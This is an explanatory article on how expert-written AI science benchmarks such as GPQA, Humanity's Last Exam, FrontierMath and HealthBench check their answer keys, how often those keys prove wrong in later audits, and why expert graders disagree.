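Agreement therefore depends heavily on which cases the researchers choose. Elmore and colleagues deliberately included far more atypia than pathologists normally see, and a single pathologist's diagnosis matched the specialists' consensus 75% of the time. In a 2016 analysis, they reweighted the same results to match the mix of biopsies among US women and estimated that the match rate would be about 92%. Experts will likewise disagree on more items in a benchmark built from deliberately difficult cases than they would in their everyday work.

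## How do expert-written science benchmarks check their answers?

People who write difficult science questions sometimes get the answers wrong, so the makers of science benchmarks usually have other experts check each question before publication. Some ask the checker to answer the question without seeing the answer key. Others show the checker the question, the key and the reasoning behind it, and ask whether it all looks right. The second method takes far less time, but a checker who has just read a plausible explanation may accept a mistake that they wouldn't have made on their own.

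### GPQA

GPQA (short for "Google-proof" questions and answers) is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, released in November 2023. Experts wrote the questions, and other experts in the same field then answered them. Skilled people from other fields also tried them, with access to the web. The answer key is probably right when the second group of experts agrees with it. If the non-experts fail, a web search is probably not enough to find the answer.

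Rein and colleagues introduced GPQA, whose main set has 448 questions. They reported that the experts who checked the questions scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes the experts later identified. Non-experts scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The 65% figure, usually called "expert accuracy", measures how often the validators agreed with the question writer. The 74% figure doesn't count mistakes that could be resolved by a second look. Even then, about a quarter of the validators' answers conflict with the key, and the score doesn't show whether the validator or the question writer was right.

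Model developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, the subset of 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

Later sources quote different expert baselines and don't always say which questions they cover. *All evaluations*, a page by the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the 65% as the expert baseline for the Diamond questions. That can't be the original validators' score on Diamond, because questions were chosen for it on the basis that both validators answered them correctly, which pushes their score on the subset above their score on the full set. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the expert baseline as 70%. A model that scored 72% would therefore be above two of the three published baselines and below the other. A fair baseline for Diamond needs experts who played no part in choosing the questions.

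The choice of baseline no longer affects who is ahead. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. *RIP classic benchmarks*, by the research group Epoch AI, calls GPQA "clearly saturated", and the testing company Vals AI has stopped running it on new models. As of 1 September 2026, the best result in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* table was 95.45%, or 189 of 198 questions.

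### How much does a match prove?

Suppose that 10% of the answer keys are wrong and that validators pick the right answer 72% of the time. If their other answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, they match a wrong key about 9% of the time. Validators would then match the key on about 66% of all items (0.9 × 72% + 0.1 × 9%), close to the 65% in GPQA. Other assumptions, such as perfect keys and weaker validators, would also fit that figure, so this is an illustration, not an estimate of GPQA's error rate.

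The table shows the results of passing 1,000 draft items through two validators and keeping only the items where the validator's answer matches the key. In the last two rows, the validators share the writer's misconception often enough to match a wrong key half the time.

| | Sound keys left | Wrong keys left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before validation | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| One match, independent mistakes | 648 | 10 | 1.5% |
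| Two matches, independent mistakes | 467 | 1 | 0.2% |
| One match, shared misconception | 648 | 50 | 7.2% |
| Two matches, shared misconception | 467 | 25 | 5.1% |

With independent mistakes, each match multiplies the odds that a key is sound by 72/10, or 7.2, so two matches raise the odds from 9:1 to about 467:1. With the shared misconception, each match multiplies the odds by only 72/50, or 1.44. Reducing the share of unsound keys among the accepted items to 0.2% again would then require eleven validators to all match the key, and only about 24 of the 900 sound items would pass.

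Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that each validator independently has an even chance of holding the misconception. Suppose instead that half of the wrong keys are mistakes that the whole field makes. Every validator gives the same wrong answers as those 50 keys, so after two rounds all 50 remain alongside about 467 sound ones. About 10% of the keys are then wrong, the same share as at the start. A third validator raises that share by rejecting more sound items and none of the 50. Extra validators help only if they can make different mistakes from the writer, so one chemist trained in another tradition may help more than two from the writer's own laboratory.

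These numbers matter most when models score near the top of the scale. If 5% of the answer keys in Diamond were wrong, about 10 of its 198 questions would be affected, and the best model in Vals AI's table missed only nine. The top three models in that table are less than two questions apart. With gaps that small, a few wrong keys could decide the ranking, and a model that had learned the field's misconceptions from its training data could score higher than one that answered correctly.

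Requiring two matches also removes 433 of the 900 sound items, nearly half, because validators got them wrong. These are likely to be the hardest questions in the draft. A benchmark maker can keep some of them by letting the validator read the explanation afterwards and admit a mistake, but a validator who has seen the key is no longer an independent check.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI wanted a much larger and harder test across all academic subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, to which nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted. Each contributor supplied a question, either a short answer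 or a set of options, and a written rationale.

Several leading models tried each question first, and only questions that stumped them went on to human reviewers. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, give the numbers at each stage:

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Attempts to stump the models | 70,000 |
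| Submissions that went to reviewers | 13,000 |
| Candidates after expert review | 6,000 |
| Public set | 2,500 |

The organisers also kept back a private set, to detect models that had merely memorised the public questions.

The human review had two rounds. In the first, one to three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field scored each question from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements. In the second, the organisers and the most careful reviewers from the first round picked the best questions.

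Neither round of review required anyone to solve the problem. Phan and colleagues estimated that reviewing would take three to five minutes per question. They told first-round reviewers to check whether the answer made sense as a possible response, but allowed them to skip this check if they lacked the knowledge or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. Many of the questions are research-level mathematics, which few specialists could solve in that time. Reviewers mainly checked that a question was original, precise and hard, and that it had a single answer of some kind.

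Reviewing answers without solving the questions keeps more questions but catches fewer mistakes. Suppose a reviewer who works this way approves 95% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. Out of the same 1,000 drafts, two reviews would keep 812 questions with correct answers instead of 467, but also 64 with wrong answers, or 7.3% of the questions kept. These approval rates are invented, but any realistic pair would show the same trade-off.

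Phan and colleagues knew about this weakness and added checks that involved solving the questions. They had experts from leading US research universities audit 300 questions, and let the question writers reply to any objection. The organisers then removed or revised questions across the dataset that had similar faults, such as answers that depended on rounding, and audited another 300. From this they estimated that experts disagree with the answers to 15.4% of the public set. A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the key is wrong, since the auditor may be mistaken. After release, they also invited the public to report faulty questions.

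Some answer keys would be hard to check however much effort went into it. The organisers accepted questions based on a contributor's own experiments, to test knowledge that isn't indexed on the internet. A reviewer can judge whether such an answer is plausible but can't look it up, and so largely has to trust the contributor. Other questions have no certain answer, and the key is the most plausible of the options. Phan and colleagues had to explain this to reviewers, who had been looking for a perfect solution.

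GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the exam, and o1, an early reasoning model, scored 8.0%. GPT-5 later scored 25.3%. According to AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*, which collects published results, Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7% with tools in April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists the full exam and GPQA Diamond as legacy evaluations, and uses a 1,000-question subset of the exam instead of the full version.

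### FrontierScience and LifeSciBench

Two newer benchmarks from OpenAI include longer tasks that would each take a second expert hours to answer from scratch.

FrontierScience has an Olympiad part and a Research part. Forty-two former medallists or coaches from international science olympiads wrote the Olympiad problems, each with a number, a formula or a short phrase as its answer. For the Research part, 45 scientists (doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors) wrote problems like those they meet in their own work, each meant to take at least three to five hours. Essay-length answers can't be checked against a single string, so the scientists also wrote a 10-point rubric for each problem. An answer passes if it earns at least seven points.

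Wang and colleagues had at least one independent expert review each Olympiad problem. They had at least two review each Research problem, because those are graded with rubrics, a newer and less precise method. The reviewers read the question, the answer or rubric, and the worked solution. If a reviewer and the writer disagreed, they either reached a consensus or discarded the problem. Experts in each field then reviewed the whole set again and cut more than 700 problems down to a public set of 160 (100 Olympiad and 60 Research). The team held back the rest.

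Adjudication by discussion can go wrong in ways that a blind answer can't. When the industrial hygienists met, they overturned many ratings on which two of them had independently agreed. A reviewer of a FrontierScience problem discusses it with the person who wrote it, who has thought about it for much longer and has a worked solution. Deferring to the writer is reasonable because the writer is usually right, but it gives little protection when the writer is wrong.

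The writers also tested draft problems on OpenAI's own models and discarded or changed the ones the models solved, so Wang and colleagues expect the benchmark to be biased against those models. GPT-5.2 still scored highest, with 77% on the Olympiad part and 25% on the Research part.

*LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) describes 750 tasks in biology and drug discovery. All 173 writers had a PhD and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. More than half of the tasks come with files, such as tables of data or microscope images. A typical task asks the model to analyse the data and recommend what to do next. The grading rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task.

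Tasks went through an average of six automated review cycles, and each had at least two rounds of expert review. Reviewers checked that the rubric rewarded only what the question asked for, that the task needed real scientific judgement, and that the facts were right. They had to base their decisions on either a verifiable answer or agreement among at least 90% of domain experts. Liu and colleagues don't give the size of these panels, but any panel of fewer than ten would have to be unanimous, because a single dissenter would bring agreement below 90%.

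A separate group of 453 experts, with an average of 12 years in the field, then assessed the finished tasks. Of the experts, 96.5% agreed that the tasks were grounded in suitable evidence or expert consensus, and 98.3% agreed that they were realistic. These ratings are good evidence that the tasks resemble the work of life scientists, but weaker evidence that the rubrics are correct. The experts rated the tasks without attempting them, so they could have missed an error such as a wrong number in one of 25 criteria.

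GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI specialised for the life sciences, did best of the five models that Liu and colleagues tested. It earned 57.6% of the available points on average and passed 36.1% of the tasks, where a pass meant at least 70% of the points. There were 171 tasks that no model passed.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, an organisation that works on pandemic prevention, published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 to measure how well models can help with practical problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the design. Sixty-eight virologists, with an average of almost six years' research experience, contributed more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. SecureBio also removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left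 322 questions, of which 221 include an image. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions in the full benchmark and uses only the 107 without images, so scores in different reports may be based on different questions.

To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions in the areas they considered themselves most expert in. They scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%.

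SecureBio describes each answer key as the consensus of a few virologists, and concludes that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying it. An expert score this low would make GPQA's method almost unusable here, because if a validator matches a sound key 22% of the time, requiring two matches would keep only about 5% of the sound questions. Peer review and editing let SecureBio keep most of the questions, but the low score also means that experts answering on their own gave the keys little support.

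### What happens to the questions that experts dispute?

All of these projects tend to remove questions on which experts disagree. GPQA Diamond does so explicitly by requiring both validators to match the answer key. FrontierScience discards problems when the writer and reviewer can't settle a dispute, and LifeSciBench requires near-unanimity where there is no verifiable answer. The submission guidelines for Humanity's Last Exam rule out subjective questions and call for a single, objectively correct answer.

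Benchmarks have a good reason to filter out questions that experts disagree on, because comparing each output with one answer key can't fairly score a question to which competent experts give two answers. Disagreement is also often a sign that a question is underspecified, in which case removing or rewriting it improves the benchmark. But the same filter removes questions that are clear and still open, and these are a large part of what scientists work on.

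Suppose a benchmark starts with 1,000 draft yes/no questions. On 800 of them, 95% of experts would give the same answer, and on the other 200, experts would split 70 to 30. The benchmark keeps a question only if its writer and two validators independently give the same answer.

| | Drafts | Chance that all three agree | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled (95 to 5) | 800 | 86% | 686 |
| Contested (70 to 30) | 200 | 37% | 74 |

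Requiring three experts to agree reduces the share of contested questions from 20% of the drafts to just under 10% of the benchmark. A model that answered every settled question correctly and had a 50% chance of being right on each contested one could still score about 95%. Requiring five experts to agree would reduce the contested share to about 5%.

The 74 contested questions that remain are also a problem. All three experts agreed on each one, so nothing in the data distinguishes them from the settled questions. On about five of the 74, all three experts happened to hold the minority view, so the benchmark will mark a model wrong for giving the answer that most of the field supports.

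Benchmark makers could reduce the loss by publishing the questions they discard along with each expert's answer, much as Plank recommends for labels in general. Researchers could then at least see how many questions the filter removed and which subjects they came from. A benchmark that dropped 5% of its draft questions over disagreements tests quite different parts of a field from one that dropped half, even if both sets of questions are described as expert-validated.

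In toxicology, the filter would keep a question about how IARC classified glyphosate and remove most questions about whether the evidence justified that classification. LifeSciBench comes closest to testing whether a model can judge evidence this way, since many of its tasks ask for a decision from messy or incomplete evidence. But where a task has no verifiable answer, its 90% rule limits it to evidence that nearly all experts interpret the same way. A high score is a reason to trust a model with that kind of evidence, but a poor guide to how the model would handle a chemical that experts disagree about.

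## How often are the answer keys wrong?

After several of the hardest science benchmarks came out, other experts worked through the questions and checked the answer keys. They estimated that 13% to 60% of the questions were faulty, depending on the benchmark and on what they counted as a fault. In some cases the key is wrong, and in others the question is underspecified and the grader marks a model wrong for making different assumptions from the question writer.

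### Humanity's Last Exam

Four groups have checked questions from Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. The exam's organisers, Phan and colleagues, ran a new check in response. A team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, *HLE-Verified*, 2026). A Yale-led team of physicists reviewed the physics questions (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026).

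| Questions checked | What counted as a fault | Share at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Whole public set (organisers) | Experts disagreed with the answer | 15.4% |
| 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions (FutureHouse) | Published evidence conflicted with the answer | 29% |
| Biology, chemistry and health subset (organisers) | Experts disagreed with the answer | 18% |
| The same subset (organisers) | A single expert disagreed | 25% |
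| Text-only questions in all subjects (Alibaba) | Auditors changed the question or the answer | about 26% |
| 202 text-only physics questions (Yale) | Question or answer was defective | at least 43% |

FutureHouse's agent, Crow, searched published papers for evidence on the answers, and independent chemists and biologists evaluated the answers and the contributors' reasoning. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse's exact figure for contradicted answers was 29%, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. That margin allows for chance but not for mistakes by the auditors. It looks small even for chance alone, since the standard formula for a 95% interval gives 5 points for 29% of 321 questions.

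One of the disputed questions asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The keyed answer is oganesson, and physicists have made only five atoms of it. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that it may be too reactive to count as noble, and that papers listing the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Another question asks how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment, and the keyed answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the US pharmacy standard as allowing an hour for vials but requiring immediate use for ampoules, and an independent expert agreed.

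For their reply, Phan and colleagues had experts review a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, and the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, which they consider close to FutureHouse's rule. They added that physicians often disagree about complex health questions.

The measured error rate can depend heavily on how many reviewers check each question and how many must object for it to be flagged. Suppose that 15% of the answer keys are wrong, and that each reviewer objects to 80% of the wrong keys and 8% of the sound ones. A single reviewer would object to 19% of the questions. With two independent reviewers, at least one would object to 27% of the questions, and both would object to 10%.

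Zhai and colleagues worked in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation separately, and several models attempted every question eight times to show where their answers differed from the key. In-house experts made the final decision and accepted 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to the questions that looked fixable, and models suggested others. In-house experts chose between the proposals or combined them, which produced 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

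Probably more than 668 of the 2,500 questions were sound to begin with. Zhai and colleagues required positive evidence that a question was valid, so a sound question that nobody could confirm went into the uncertain group. They limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, which left most doubtful questions in the humanities and engineering uncertain. Some repaired questions had faults only in the explanation, which graders don't use.

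Their test scores give a better estimate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points on the full text-only exam after the repairs, and 29.9 points on the subset where the auditors had changed the question or the answer. If the whole gain came from that subset, the subset must make up 7.8/29.9, or about 26%, of the text-only questions. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for two more. These estimates don't include any faults among the uncertain questions.

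Most of the faulty answers were wrong, rather than vague, incomplete or badly formatted. In biology and medicine, the share was 97%. One key placed the cause of a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye, in the wrong part of the brainstem. The auditors found physics harder to settle: of the physics questions that failed the first stage, they judged only 30% to be properly stated and were uncertain about roughly two thirds.

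The repairs raised every model's score but barely changed the ranking on the full exam. The ranking changed more on the repaired questions, where GPT-5.2 went from third place to first.

### FrontierMath

Mathematics should have the most reliable answer keys, because a proof can settle the answer. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of original problems, with funding from OpenAI. The problems typically take a specialist several hours, and the hardest take several days. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level.

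On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Human reviewers then checked the problems, and a month later Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced a new version that addressed errors in 42% of them.

| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
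|---|---|---|
| Problems in the first version | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in the new version | 295 | 43 |

Probably few of the AI-assisted review's flags were false alarms, since the final figure was higher than the share it had flagged. The reviewers repaired nearly all the faulty problems in the lower tiers but had to remove 7 of the 19 faulty ones in Tier 4. A research-level problem may have no known answer once its flaw is found. Scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarises Epoch's posts.

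### Why hard benchmarks collect errors

Many benchmark makers keep only the questions that current models fail, which raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions, 500 of which (5%) have a wrong key. A strong model gets most of the sound questions right, and the benchmark makers discard those. But the model seldom gives the same wrong answer as a faulty key (the table assumes it does so for 5% of them), so nearly all the faulty questions stay in.

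| Sound questions the model solves | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Share of kept questions with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,500 | 475 | 5% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 475 | 9% |
| 80% | 1,900 | 475 | 20% |
| 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 99% | 95 | 475 | 83% |

In general, if a share *e* of the submitted keys is wrong, and the model solves a share *s* of the sound questions and matches a share *m* of the wrong keys, then

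share of kept questions with a wrong key = *e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)]

The contributors don't have to become any more careless for the share to rise. It rises because the model improves.

Humanity's Last Exam used this kind of filter, which let through about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong key and models' answers matched the key on 5% of those, 3,325 of the 13,000 questions, or 26%, would have had wrong keys before human review. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real starting rate and many attempts were probably rewordings of the same question. Rewording may itself make the problem worse, since a contributor who keeps changing a question until every model fails may succeed by making it ambiguous. FutureHouse blamed the incentives for "gotcha" questions so contrived that they confused their own writers.

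Difficulty also causes errors without any filter. A long calculation gives the writer more chances to slip, and fewer people are able to notice.

The same arithmetic applies to a finished benchmark in which 5% of the keys are wrong. If a model solves 80% of the questions with correct keys, wrong keys will cause about a fifth of its apparent failures. If a later model solves 95% of those questions on the same benchmark, wrong keys will cause about half of its apparent failures. Someone who inspects the failures of the best available model should therefore expect to find many faults in the benchmark, even if most of its questions are sound.

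### Six physics benchmarks

Ansari and colleagues audited six physics benchmarks. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics contain problems like those in courses and competitions. Specialists wrote the other three: the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics), CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter, and CritPt, which covers most areas of current physics research.

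The auditors distinguished three reasons why a model might lose a mark. A *model error* means the question and key are sound and the model's answer is wrong. A *grader error* means the model's answer is right but the grader rejected it. For example, PHYBench's automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. A *benchmark error* means the question or the key is defective. For example, one PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector without giving a distance or a speed, and the answer in the key is 33 nanoseconds.

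Some benchmark errors were easy to spot. An HLE-Physics question about the apparent angles between four stars asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). Neither part of that ratio can be negative, yet the key was −√2. The question's writer derived the right expression but then made an arithmetic mistake, and the correct answer is 2 − √2. Other errors took a specialist to see. A CritPt problem asks for the energy of a magnetic model but doesn't say which of two common spin conventions to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four.

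| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 | 21 | unknown | 5 |

For the first four benchmarks, the auditors reviewed only the 250 of 502 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. They attributed only 12 of those failures (5%) to the model, but with a model this strong, most failures would come from benchmark errors even if such errors were rare. The share of all questions with benchmark errors is a better measure of quality. That share is at least 13% for PHYBench, 18% for UGPhysics, 26% for PRISM-Physics and 43% for HLE-Physics, and could be higher because nobody checked the questions the model passed. For the last two benchmarks,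 specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them, and found errors in 60% of CMT-Benchmark and 38% of the CritPt challenges they covered.

GPT-5.6-Sol's scores rose on all six benchmarks after the audit:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
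| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

These increases have different causes. Removing the 13 defective questions could raise the PHYBench score only from 26.5% to about 30%. The other 60 points came from replacing the grader with a language model that can recognise equivalent formulas.

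On HLE-Physics, the auditors removed the defective questions without repairing any, and this removal can account for the whole increase in the model's score. Before the audit, the model scored 47.3% on 202 questions, which is about 96 correct answers. If all 96 were to questions that remained after the audit, the model would have scored about 82% on those 116 questions, more than the 78.7% it did score. GPT-5.6-Sol had also already answered 104 of the 116 correctly at least once, in the run that Ansari and colleagues used to select cases for review.

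The 78.7% is thus a poor estimate of how the model would do on 202 sound questions of the same difficulty. Its score on the full set would be about 88% if it got the physics right in all 86 of the removed questions, and about 45% if it got the physics right in none of them. Ansari and colleagues note that the model often gave a correct solution where the key was wrong, so 45% is surely too low.

CMT-Benchmark provides cleaner evidence that faulty questions and keys held the scores down. The auditors repaired 29 of its 50 questions, removed only one, and used the same grader before and after, yet GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose by 26 points. The auditors didn't simply adopt the model's answers. One question asks which of four statements about a magnetic model are true. The key listed a and c, while GPT-5.6-Sol answered a and b. After the auditors added the missing assumptions, the correct answer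 was a, b and c, which GPT-5.6-Sol then gave.

The CritPt result is the hardest to interpret. The 32.3% score comes from Artificial Analysis and covers all 70 challenges. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official answers, so their specialists solved 56 of the challenges themselves and compared the model's answers with their own. The model scored 82.6% on those 56 before anyone repaired a question, and the repairs added only about five points.

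The choice of challenges can't explain the jump from 32.3%. Even if the model had failed all 14 challenges that the specialists left out, its 82.6% on the other 56 would still amount to 66% of all 70. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, which is plausible given how often the graders of PHYBench and PRISM-Physics rejected correct answers. But without the official answers, they couldn't tell a strict grader from a wrong key. The specialists, who were free to use AI tools, may also have sometimes made the same mistakes as the model. As outside support, Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the problem statements and that its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version.

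### Finding mistakes in the experts' own solutions

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Each would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The organisers kept problems whether or not AI agents could solve them, so the filter described above can't have concentrated errors in this set.

The key still had errors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several problems. The organisers consulted the experts who had contributed those problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The experts corrected their work, and each corrected answer matched Astra's, which brought its score to 49 out of 50. Each wrong answer in the key would have lowered Astra's score by two percentage points.

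Experts can easily make mistakes in problems like these. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of its conditions. One such problem, about black holes, moves a published calculation from five dimensions to four. Two weaker agents got it wrong by using formulas from the paper that hold only in five dimensions. An expert who adapts old code or notes can make the same kind of mistake, and because the answer is new, there is no published result to check it against.

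Other faults were in the questions. An automated check after the final runs found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, so the organisers changed the key to accept the conventions the agents had used. The only problem Astra failed, which no other agent solved either, asks for a differential equation whose solution matches a given curve. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that solving it depends on "some play on the terms in the prompt", but they kept it because researchers also have to work from imprecise data. A stricter auditor might well have removed it.

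These corrections are more convincing than an outside auditor's would be, because the experts who conceded the errors had written the solutions themselves. However, when they rechecked their work, they knew that Astra had reached a different answer, and some had originally used AI tools to solve their problems.

### How far can the audits be trusted?

An audit that examines only a model's failures can raise the model's score but never lower it, because it misses cases where the model gave the same wrong answer as the key. The re-examination of answers in TheoPhysEval had this limitation, as did four of the six physics audits. Such cases are probably rare in TheoPhysEval, because most of its answers are numbers that are very hard to match by accident, so the model would have to make the same mistake as the expert. They are more likely with multiple-choice questions, where a model can match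 a wrong key by guessing.

Checking only one model's failures can also distort comparisons between models. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol led Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6 points before the audit and by 14 points after it. The auditors had removed only faulty questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. Faulty questions that it passed and Gemini failed stayed in the test, so part of the larger lead may be an artefact of the audit. On CMT-Benchmark, where the auditors reviewed every question, the lead shrank from 10.5 points to 9.2. Auditors can avoid the problem with little extra work by also checking a random sample of the answers that the grader marked correct.

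Auditors may also be too willing to accept the model's answer. The physics students who reviewed the 250 failures saw the question, the key, the model's response and a preliminary AI-written review. A fluent derivation can lead a reader to reject a correct key. The specialists who audited CritPt and CMT-Benchmark were better protected because they were instructed to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution.

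The physics auditors also disagreed with each other. Two students independently reviewed 196 of the 250 failures and chose the same cause for 140, or 71%. Kappa was about 0.46, assuming both used the three labels in the same proportions as the final results. A third reviewer settled the disagreements, most of which were about whether to blame the key or the grader, which doesn't affect the verdict on the model. But in 22 cases one student blamed the model and the other didn't, and the final count has only 12 model errors. Even if all 22 were the model's fault, it would be responsible for at most 34 of the 250 failures, or 14%. The disagreements therefore don't overturn the finding that most of the failures weren't genuine, but they do make the 5% figure for model errors imprecise.

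Corrections to an answer key can also be disputed. One computer science question in Humanity's Last Exam is about speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asks what share of the draft is accepted when the same model does both jobs. The original key said slightly less than 100%, because the two steps run different computations on the hardware and round numbers differently. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. But the original answer is right for real machines, and its writer could reasonably argue that the question was underspecified rather than the answer wrong.

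The auditors' interests may also matter. FutureHouse builds literature-search agents and used one to find the errors. Alibaba develops the Qwen models and tested two of them on its own corrected version of the exam. Epoch AI's 42% is easier to believe in this respect, because Epoch was reporting faults in its own benchmark.

FutureHouse's criterion has another weakness, because an answer can conflict with a published paper and still be right. Humanity's Last Exam accepted questions based on contributors' own experiments, and a new result that overturns an old one will contradict the literature. Failing to find support for an answer is even weaker evidence that it is wrong. One question asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been seen to eat, and the key says nectar. The contributor referred to several papers that recorded this, but FutureHouse couldn't find them. It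 cited a study of the stomach contents of snakeflies and their relatives that had found aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar. That makes the key doubtful, but a single reliable sighting of an adult snakefly eating nectar would make it correct.

The criterion works best where published papers agree. Where they disagree, almost any answer will conflict with some peer-reviewed paper. If a question asked whether glyphosate causes cancer, an auditor applying the criterion could fault either a yes or a no in the answer key.

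## Why do experts disagree when they grade long answers?

Benchmarks with long answers, such as FrontierScience and LifeSciBench, rely on rubrics, which break the grading into many small decisions. Experts still disagree about whether a response meets a given criterion.

### How HealthBench works

The best evidence comes from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, one criterion gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?*).

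The score is the sum of the points for the criteria a response meets, divided by the most it could have earned. If the positive criteria are worth 7, 5 and 8 points and the response meets only the first two, it scores 12/20, or 60%. If the grader decides that it also meets a criterion worth −8, the score drops to 4/20, or 20%. Disagreement over a single criterion can therefore change the score by 40 percentage points.

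A language model, GPT-4.1, makes these decisions one criterion at a time. To check the model, OpenAI had physicians judge a sample of responses against 34 criteria that recur across conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion.

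The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians who assigned labels at random in that proportion would disagree about 35% of the time. Kappa is therefore only about 0.37.

### Physicians, criteria and cases

Borgohain and Mariathas used a variance decomposition to find out where the variation in labels comes from. With "met" counted as 1 and "not met" as 0, a lenient physician has a high average across the criteria they grade, and an easily met criterion has a high average across physicians. The statistical model uses these patterns to estimate how much of the total variance comes from differences between physicians and how much from differences between criteria. The remaining variance, called the residual, is specific to the individual case.

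| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Single case (residual) | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The first two figures are easier to interpret as square roots. A physician one standard deviation more lenient than average marks criteria as met about 7 percentage points more often, while physicians mark a criterion one standard deviation easier than average as met about 17 points more often. Differences in physicians' strictness therefore explain little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

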